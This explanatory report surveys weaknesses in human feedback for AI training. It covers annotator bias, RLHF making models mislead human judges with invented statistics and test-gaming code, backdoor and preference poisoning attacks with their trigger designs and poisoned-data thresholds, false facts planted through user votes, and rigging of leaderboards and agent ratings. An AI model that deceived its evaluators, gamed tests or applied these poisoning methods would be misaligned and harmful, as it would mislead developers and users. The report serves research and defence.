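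Even a real change of mind can reflect a preference. A person who chooses a short answer three times out of four has a weak preference for short answers, and a reward model can learn from it. Whether the Kanye answer seems balanced or evasive may depend on what the participant had just been discussing. PRISM participants also rated opening answers from several models side by side, so their rating of the same greeting might have depended on the alternatives shown with it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that large swings could come from genuine but unstable preferences, and they did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

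Consistency does not guarantee good judgement either. An annotator who always picks the longer answer or always takes the user's side would pass any test of consistency.

### Tired and distressed annotators

Fatigue does limited damage if it makes people click at random, but more if they fall back on the same shortcut, such as choosing the answer with more citations. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* reported that their cognitive load was overwhelming and that they relied on such cues, but the paper says only that the load may have influenced its results.

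In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who work under sustained stress, or who read a great deal about abuse and suicide, may come to favour answers that comfort the user immediately and delay practical advice. A model trained on their choices would learn to do the same.

This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how many labels come from annotators under strain or how much strain changes their choices. As an illustration, if 20% of labels came from such annotators, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer would rise by three points. A pair that would otherwise split evenly would split 53 to 47, as in the length example.

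The paper also considers annotators who share working conditions. If 1,000 annotators worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group, the data would be only as informative as judgements from about 48 independent people. The correlation does not make the average shift larger, but it makes the shift harder to estimate.

There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, who may work for the same suppliers under similar conditions, but little evidence about people who compare model outputs. Data suppliers could use their own records to test whether distressing material makes annotators prefer comforting answers. If it does, that preference should grow with exposure, and the trained model should become more comforting mainly in conversations about loss or crisis. If preferences stay stable after allowing for the topic,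 the model version and changes in the instructions, the effect is less likely.

### Why better agents are harder to judge

A rested annotator with firm opinions may still be unable to tell whether an agent did its job. Trajectories in the software-engineering setup that Zhang describes average 131,000 tokens. As ordinary prose, that would be about 100,000 words, or more than six hours of reading. A model's capability can add to the difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models' outputs are harder to criticise, and that several oversight methods succeed less often as the system under review becomes stronger.

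Training can make outputs harder to judge if it rewards whatever convinces the judge. Wen and colleagues reported this effect in 2024 after training two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs, using an automatic stand-in for human approval. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with up to three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

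| Task | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more coherent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the judges thought to run but failed others, because training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

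In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original experiment's code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model had not seen the stories. When they repeated the training for the general reward model with the newer Llama 3.1 and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With Llama 3.1 and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, whereas in the original setup it had fallen while the reward rose.

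The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The replication covered one of the three setups and did not include human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would find the newer model's wrong answers more convincing. It also doesn't contradict the original finding that people accepted more wrong answers. The cuts meant that the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so only a more persuasive argument could earn a higher score. An agent could be in the same situation whenever a task is too hard for it and its judge can't check the result.

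### Helping the judge

One response is to give people smaller things to judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check single sentences from Gemini models instead of whole answers. The team also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence level. People took over the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

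| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority of people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with those people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The effect of the help depended on what people were shown. On the uncertain sentences, people who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than people without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%), and no less accurate when it was wrong. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, because they trusted the AI in the cases where it was least reliable.

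By a later round of the experiment, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered accuracy. The pool of participants had more practice by then, which had raised individual accuracy without help from 75.1% to 82.7%, a larger gain than most forms of assistance had produced.

Extra time should help too, but these studies provide little evidence of how much. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges spent 558 seconds on the trained model's outputs, compared with 540 before, and still made more mistakes, but 18 seconds is too small a difference to show much about the effect of extra time. The people who set the correct answers for the story questions had no time limit, which is a reason to expect more time to improve judgements, though it also makes them more expensive.

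AI critics, which look for flaws in another model's work, can find errors that people miss, but they also report errors that don't exist. Jain and colleagues note that OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, yet people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and little-known topics in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting accuracy was so low because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether it was right or not, did not improve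 accuracy. After the debate, a single judge was still only moderately better than a coin toss. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, and discussion after the debate brought no further gain.

An AI judge would be cheaper, but in most of the tests debate did not significantly help AI judges. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Panels of different models did better.

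Developers can also use debate in training, where the debaters learn from the judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues cite early evidence that this reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite an experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

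## Poisoning by paid contributors

Poisoning means deliberately adding false or misleading items to the training data to change how the model behaves, whereas honest annotators can skew training by accident. A paid contributor can poison the data without breaking into any system, because the developer has asked for their judgement.

What an attacker can achieve depends largely on which part of the data they control. In the refund example, trajectory A checks the order before paying and trajectory B pays immediately. An attacker who wants the agent to behave like B has different options at each level of control:

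| What the attacker controls | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Mark B as better than A whenever such a pair appears |
| Prompts and labels | Write customer messages about a chosen subject, then mark the unchecked refund as better |
| Whole demonstrations or comparisons | Write the unchecked refund themselves and present it as good work |
| Rubrics | Give speed more weight than checking, so that B earns the higher score |

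Ordinary users can attack too, though usually only through their own prompts and votes.

Some attackers may want to do general damage, though random wrong labels do little harm in a large dataset. Others may want to bias the agent on one subject, for example by making it praise a company's products. Others may want to plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the agent behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A shop's agent might then check every order except those from customers who use the phrase.

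### How many labels an attacker needs

When 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the reward model learns to score A 0.85 higher than B. If an attacker flips 20 of those 70 labels, A and B have 50 each and the gap disappears. Flipping 40 reverses it to −0.85.

An attacker who controls accounts but can't change other people's labels would need about 29 accounts to erase the gap between A and B. Twenty aren't enough, because about six of 20 annotators picked at random would have preferred B anyway. If all 20 choose B, A still wins by 56 to 44, a gap of 0.24.

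An attacker can flip far fewer labels if the subject is rare. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has only five about refunds to gift cards, and all five favour checking first. Flipping three of them creates a three-to-two majority for paying immediately. The gap on those five becomes −0.41, although the attacker has changed only 0.003% of the labels. Three flips might not be enough in practice, because the reward model also learns from comparisons about other kinds of refund.

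The attacker's share of the whole dataset is therefore a poor measure of the danger. If 90% of the 500 comparisons on a subject favour checking, the gap is 2.20. Flipping 1,000 labels at random across the whole dataset lowers this gap only to about 2.11, but flipping 300 of the subject's labels that favour checking lowers it to −0.85.

An attacker's influence is most concentrated when the poisoned examples contain a trigger that appears in nobody else's prompts. The attacker then supplies all the labels for prompts with the trigger, so no honest labels contradict them. The model still has to learn that the trigger overrides what it has learned about otherwise similar prompts, which is why backdoors take more than a handful of examples.

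### What the early attacks achieved

An attacker who can only change labels is the most restricted of these. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset and trained LLaMA-7B on the result by reinforcement learning. They aimed to make the model's answers longer, which costs users more because companies commonly charge by the token. Their method, RankPoison, selects flips that strongly favour longer answers but have little effect on safety.

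The poisoned model gave a longer answer than an unpoisoned one to 73.1% of prompts, and average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. When the researchers instead flipped the preference labels of randomly chosen pairs in which the longer answer had lost, the model gave a longer answer to 57.1% of prompts. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with careful selection and to 13.7% with random selection, so careful selection made the attack stronger and less noticeable.

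Part of this effect came from removing the original reward model's preference for short answers. That model scored the longer answer higher in only 42% of test pairs, compared with 50% for the poisoned model. RankPoison requires access to the entire dataset, whereas a real annotator sees one task at a time.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) let the attacker control prompts as well. Their simulated annotator writes harmful requests that contain a secret trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants a model that obeys any harmful request containing the trigger. They altered Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons in this way and trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows results for the smaller model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer answer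 higher.

| Poisoned share | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

Poisoning even 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger never fell, so a standard test would have missed the poisoning. Concentrating the attack again helped the attacker. When all the poisoned prompts concerned one harmful topic, poisoning 3% of the data was enough to change the final model, though the backdoor had little effect on other topics.

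*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who adds whole comparisons to the training data. The added answers, written by another model, praise or criticise a particular company or group. The researchers trained FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on two datasets, with the added pairs making up 1% of the comparisons in one and 4.6% in the other. In each of three rounds, the model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

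An attack counted as successful if the opinion the attacker wanted became more common in each round and reached at least 10% of answers. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of the final answers mentioned the target favourably, even when the question was unrelated. A developer would surely notice a model that mentions the same soft drink in every answer, so a competent attacker would have to aim for a weaker effect.

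The results also vary greatly between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on data that was 3% poisoned. The poisoned data was meant to make the models mention a chosen name or subject when a trigger appeared. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally.

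Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The average rise was 67 points for Llama-2-7b and 12 for the larger Llama-2 model, but in the Qwen-2.5 family it was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. Llama-3.1-8b mentioned one politician 47 points more often but barely changed when the target was immigration, so a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

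### Why a corrupted reward model may not change the agent

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the reward model was almost as corrupt at 4% poisoning as at 5%, but the backdoor reached the final model only at 5%. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers the model itself writes, and the attacker does not choose those answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand triggered prompts, the roughly 1,700 triggered prompts at 4% would yield about two harmful answers to reward. Rando and Tramèr point out that more poisoned prompts give the model more chances to produce the rewarded behaviour. When training went through the prompts twice, 3% poisoning was also enough.

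The attack depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning. If the developer used new prompts, the trigger might never appear at that stage, and the model would then have no chance to learn the behavior that the corrupted reward model rewards.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their attacks always worked when more than 5.3% of the model's answers already mentioned the target in the intended tone before reinforcement learning. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model also preferred the poisoned answer to a good ordinary one at least 82.8% of the time. An unpoisoned reward model choosing among the poisoned model's answers picked few that mentioned the target, unless most of the answers did. The researchers therefore suggest getting demonstrations and comparisons from separate sources.

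DPO has no separate reward model to corrupt, but a model can still learn a preference without changing its behaviour. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two models on comparisons, 10% of which were poisoned. The poisoned comparisons favoured negative answers about AI whenever the prompt concerned it.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
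| Poisoned pairs in which the model favoured the attacker's answer, before training | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after training | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New prompts that drew a negative answer, before training | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after training | 30% | 7% |

The likely reason is that DPO only compares the two answers in a pair. If the attacker's answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and the other with ten in a billion, training can reverse their order and still leave both so improbable that the model nearly always writes something else. But the first measure uses the training pairs and the second uses new prompts, so some of the difference may come from the model failing to generalise. Wu and colleagues also trained each model only once.

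### Poison in more than one stage

Those experiments suggest that an attacker would do better to poison the demonstrations as well, so that the model already produces the unwanted behaviour when preference training begins. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested this with Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. They first trained each model on demonstrations, some of which showed it obeying a harmful request that contained a trigger, and then on comparisons, some with flipped labels. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, with DPO as the second stage:

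| Poisoned demonstrations | Poisoned comparisons | Harmful answers when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The first percentage counts only demonstrations of refusing a harmful request. There were 4,500 of these, so 0.5% is about 23 examples. Poisoning 2% of them gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% before preference training. Honest comparisons then reduced that rate to almost zero, but they had only suppressed the backdoor, since a small amount of poison in preference training brought it back.

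When training used a reward model and reinforcement learning, flipping 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Flipping the comparisons and also poisoning the demonstrations produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. This may explain part of Rando and Tramèr's success at 5%, because they also used their poisoned examples in the demonstration stage, although they say their attack works without this.

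Each attack seems harmless by itself, which Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion". But the combined attacks used the same trigger in both stages. When two attackers chose different triggers, each trigger mostly had its own separate effect, and with reinforcement learning both effects were close to zero. The main danger is therefore one party that can reach both stages, such as a data supplier that sells a developer both demonstrations and comparisons, or anyone who can tamper with the supplier's files.

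When the researchers added DPO training on clean data between fine-tuning on the poisoned demonstrations and reinforcement learning, a poisoned reward model could no longer restore the backdoor.

### Finding the cheapest flips

Recent theoretical work asks how few labels an attacker could change. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from the fact that a reward model represents every output by a fixed number of features, usually a few thousand. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips produce the same reward model, and an attacker can pick the smallest. The problem is to

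minimise the sum of |change in label i|

so that the sum of (change in label i × difference in features for pair i) = the total the attack requires

If length is the only feature and the length differences in the flipped pairs must add up to 12, the attacker could flip twelve pairs whose answers differ by one unit, or four pairs whose answers differ by three. RankPoison uses a rough version of this idea by flipping the pairs whose answers differ most in length.

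Kusaka and colleagues used their method to reduce the number of labels flipped in a RankPoison attack, which had originally flipped 5% of them. The method removed 20–30% of the flips on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and 8–13% on one of 73,907. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820, which had fewer comparisons than features. Even the largest reduction left about 5,600 labels to flip, and the attack then lengthened answers by 27%, compared with 55% before the reduction. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features and can set the proportion of annotators who choose each answer.

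Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO on a fixed dataset, for a simplified type of model. They proved that flipping a given label always pushes training in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker's task is then to find a set of pushes that add up to the required change. Since no single push can be larger than 2β,

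number of flips ≥ (pull of the honest data away from the attacker's target) / 2β

With β at 0.1 and a pull of 10, the attack needs at least 50 flips. It may need many more, or be impossible, because the available pushes may not point in the right direction. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. Their algorithms found the right seven flips among 50 comparisons, in a problem the researchers had constructed so that those seven would work. The test shows that an attacker with the whole dataset could quickly find good flips if they exist, but not that most datasets contain them.

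### Does a bigger dataset dilute the poison?

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to an honest dataset. According to Yang and colleagues, this number grows in proportion to the amount of honest data. That seems hard to reconcile with a backdoor that needs only 23 bad demonstrations and 1% of the comparisons.

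Much of the difference comes from the attacker's goal. In the theory, the attacker must make the trained model match a chosen target in all situations at once, including those where a lot of honest data supports different behaviour. A backdoor has to change only one behaviour, in response to a trigger that never appears in honest data. The theory does make some things easier for the attacker by assuming that they know the whole environment and can write an answer with any features they need. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, which removes the obstacle that protected Rando and Tramèr's models at 4%.

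This last assumption may also explain a disagreement about DPO. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than reinforcement learning does when the attacker's target is far from that model. But in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, DPO was much easier to poison, perhaps because reinforcement learning in practice tries only a limited number of answers.

The two kinds of result also contradict each other less than they seem to. An attack that has to poison 1% of the comparisons has to poison ten times as many when the dataset is ten times as large, as the theory predicts. Rando and Tramèr, like Sanderson and colleagues, varied the poisoned share of a fixed dataset, so their experiments don't show whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough at any scale. To test that, researchers would have to hold the number constant and add honest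 data.

### Rubrics, tests and simulated workplaces

Tampered evaluation material has been studied less in this setting than tampered labels. In the closest experiments, the main ones by Wu and colleagues, the attacker publishes a benchmark, or training data advertised as improving the score on one, and the developer adopts the data because it does raise the score. The benchmark score improved in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the planted behaviour then appeared in 82–100% of tests with the trigger, although only 2–10% of the examples were poisoned. The attack also worked when a language model had rewritten the poisoned test questions as new training examples and a filter had removed close copies.

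These tests used models with three or four billion parameters and plain text tasks. Wu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which poisoned benchmarks led coding agents to produce vulnerable code. The poison acted through the agents' prompts and surrounding software, leaving the underlying models unchanged.

Neither experiment tested what a dishonest rubric author could do, but the way rubrics work gives some indication. In the warfarin example, rewording one criterion put the dangerous answer ahead of the safe one. That edit would misdirect every attempt the agent made at the question, while a flipped label affects one comparison among thousands. If only a few experts write the rubrics for a specialty, a dishonest one could control a large part of what the agent learns there. Reviewers can read a rubric, but they may find it hard to tell a deliberate loophole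 from a mistake.

Simulated workplaces have a similar weakness. Sanderson and colleagues note that when a program calculates the reward by fixed rules, there are no preference labels to poison. But someone still has to write the program, and a check that confirms only that the customer was paid would reward an agent for paying without looking up the order.

### From small open models to commercial developers

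The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the training experiments involved an agent using tools over many turns. The researchers simulated dishonest annotators by editing finished datasets, and nobody reviewed the labels before training. Commercial developers discard suspicious batches, combine human preferences with other rewards, and train in many stages, any of which might weaken a backdoor. They can also use training methods that limit the influence of bad labels.

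Other differences favour the attacker. A real annotator often sees answers from the model in training and can adapt to them, but Rando and Tramèr could not simulate this with an old dataset. Specialist projects may also have few contributors, so one person supplies a large share of the data. The experiments show that poisoned feedback can plant a backdoor, but the percentages from them are not thresholds for a commercial model.

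An attacker might be able to poison 5% of the data, although Rando and Tramèr consider this "likely impractical". The 115 contributors to the dataset they used supplied nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average. Five per cent of the harmlessness comparisons is about 2,100, so two average contributors could have supplied that many if they had compared only for harmlessness. In a workforce of 30,000, each person's share would normally be tiny, but someone with many accounts could have a larger one.

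None of these studies documents a real attack by a paid contributor, because the researchers poisoned the data themselves. The public accounts of the Bulba spam and the Mercor breach do not report one either. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that developers are safe, because a good backdoor leaves ordinary test results unchanged, and a developer that found one might not disclose it.

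## Manipulation through user votes, public leaderboards and agent ratings

Paid contributors have to be hired before they can poison feedback, but anyone can click thumbs-up in a chatbot, vote on a public leaderboard, or rate an agent in an open registry. These users can't see or edit the training data, but they can have a large effect if they cast many votes or choose carefully what to vote on.

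### Planting facts with thumbs-up votes

Hilel and colleagues showed that users' votes on a chatbot's answers can teach the model false facts, not just change its tone and style. The model writes the answers, but the user casts the vote and writes the prompt, and the prompt influences which answers are available to rate.

The attacker picks a question that other users might ask and a false answer to it. They then write a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give the false answer or a normal one, upvote the false answer when it appears, and downvote the normal one. The prompt needs to produce both answers because the attacker cannot upvote a false answer that never appears, and votes can hardly raise the probability of one that always does. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to give the false answer to the attacker's prompt and, to some extent, to people who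 ask the question normally.

The researchers tried this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using KTO, a training method that works with single votes. They trained it on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, to plant claims about invented things, such as a jungle animal. Training raised the share of test questions on which the model favoured the false statement from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question itself. An attacker who could write the training answers directly, as some paid contributors can, reached 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed around 60%, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

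More clean data gave only weak protection. In a second experiment, Hilel and colleagues planted false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the US stock market in one day, with 1,000 poisoned examples:

| Clean examples | Poisoned share of the data | False news favoured, without poison | False news favoured, with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 32% | 73% |

Five times as much clean data reduced the attack's effect from 58 percentage points to 41. The clean examples were about other subjects, so nothing in them contradicted the false news.

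The same method made the model favour code that skips a security check in 53% of tests, up from at most 3%. That took much more poisoned data, 2,000 of 5,000 examples.

All these percentages come from two-option questions, in which the researchers recorded which statement the model gave the higher probability. They don't measure how often the model would state the false fact in a conversation. It might do so much less often, as in the DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues.

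Hilel and colleagues tested one model and one training method, and did not attack any deployed product. In a product with millions of votes, an attacker would need a very large number of accounts, or would have to vote very often, to supply even 9% of them, and companies may already filter out such votes. But companies do train commercial models on user votes, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A shop that trained its agent on customers' votes could end up with an agent that misstates the refund policy, even though no customer had written any of its training answers.

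### Rigged votes on a leaderboard

The best-known public leaderboard for language models is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user enters a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the user votes for the better answer before the site reveals their names. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as developers do when they train a reward model, except that each AI model gets a single score for all its answers. On Arena's scale,

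P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

so a model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of its comparisons. A high rank brings publicity and investment, which gives companies a reason to cheat. Rigged votes could also end up in training data, since developers such as NVIDIA train reward models on votes from Arena.

The main protection against rigging is that voters don't know which models they are comparing. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy to get around. They collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most target models with more than 95% accuracy, and the whole exercise cost about $440. An attacker can then keep sending prompts until the target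 model appears, and vote for it. The researchers, who worked with Arena's developers, simulated this on past votes:

| Change in rank | Votes for the target model | Prompts the attacker must send |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to send so many prompts because each model appeared in only about one comparison in 65.

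*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can also use comparisons in which the target model does not appear. Suppose model A is just behind model B. When B meets a weak model, C, the attacker votes for C. B's score falls, and A can overtake it without taking part. In a simulation with about 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 new comparisons raised a model by about four places if the attacker voted only for the target, and by about ten if they rigged every comparison. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a rank, but the main tests used 20,000. In several of these tests the target started in 92nd place, and low-ranked models are easier to move. When the attacker had to guess the models' identities on a smaller leaderboard of 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

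Honest votes can also be used to manipulate a ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) took about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models and added up to 10,000 copies of real users' votes on prompts in whichever language suited the target model best. Adding votes on Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. Looking for dishonest voters would not help against this attack, because each vote is a fair judgement of the two answers. Arena could give every language equal weight, but then a few Hungarian voters would have as much influence as thousands of English-speaking ones, which might make ordinary vote rigging easier.

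Fleisig and colleagues also added ten copies of a model that usually lost to the target but not to the target's rivals. This raised some targets by up to 15 places, for the same reason that adding a blank form changed which ending won in the earlier example. Combining extra copies with selected prompts moved one model by 45 places. When wins by low-ranked models counted for less, extra copies raised a target by at most 8 places instead of 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

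None of these researchers rigged the live site, and when Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to rig it. Having more votes also gives a leaderboard some protection. Fleisig and colleagues could move many models up two or three places with fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, but they found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's total votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same move might take about 100,000 rigged ones. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the one Fleisig and colleagues studied.

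### Publishing only the best score

A company can also improve its rank by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, without rigging any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 private versions on Arena in the period before it released Llama 4. Google had ten in the first three months of 2025.

Every score depends partly on luck, and the best of many scores probably reflects more good luck than most. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard error of about ten. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with that standard error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

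The researchers' own simulation gave larger gains, but they reported them inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena replied that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of comparisons between equal models. It said that this gain disappears as new votes come in, and pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped.

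New votes correct for luck, but not for a company choosing the version that Arena's voters like best, because voters will keep preferring that version. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is true if voters prefer better answers, but a version that wins by being longer or more flattering would also keep its lead.

Singh and colleagues also argued that private testing was unfair because only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had models on Arena. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Private testing also gives companies more of Arena's prompts to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training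 from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 version, a model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that offers early access on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Retired models now appear on a public list. But companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit private testing to about three versions at a time and publish every score permanently. In an older document, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised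 to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but the 2026 rules mention sharing only a fraction of the data.

### Agent ratings that almost anyone can give

Arena's voters have at least seen two answers, whereas ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, does not require raters to have seen an agent's work. The registries are on blockchains (shared public ledgers) and are meant to help people and agents decide whether to do business with an agent they don't know. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators.

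Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They checked each rating's attached file for proof of a payment or a link to a task.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
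| Median cost of giving a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some reviewers might have used an agent without attaching the evidence. The researchers therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of transfer that agents there normally use for payment, and found that only 6.2% had.

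These conditions make a Sybil attack cheap. In such an attack, one party uses many false identities to gain many votes. A new account on a blockchain needs no name, phone number or deposit, so an owner who can't rate their own agent can open another account and rate it from there. To raise an agent's average to a target with ratings of 100, the owner needs

number of ratings = existing ratings × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

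rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90, at a total cost of about one cent on Base. The median agent needs just one. The registry doesn't even enforce a maximum or minimum of ordinary size, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, down to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent that, but not an attack with enough accounts to outnumber the honest reviewers.

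The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than those for missing evidence. Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer and grouped reviewers funded by the same account. A company that sets up accounts for its customers could innocently create the same pattern, but this is less likely given that the largest groups worked through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels. Not all of the flagged ratings were flattering. Where an agent also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

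The study does not show that anyone lost money because of a false rating. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. On Base, the median agent in the study's payment data had received only 70 cents, though that is 259 times the cost of a rating.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

No defence keeps out an attacker who can pay enough real people to vote, but a good one makes the attack expensive. Huang and colleagues calculate the cost as

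accounts needed × price of an account + actions × price of an action + cost of the classifier

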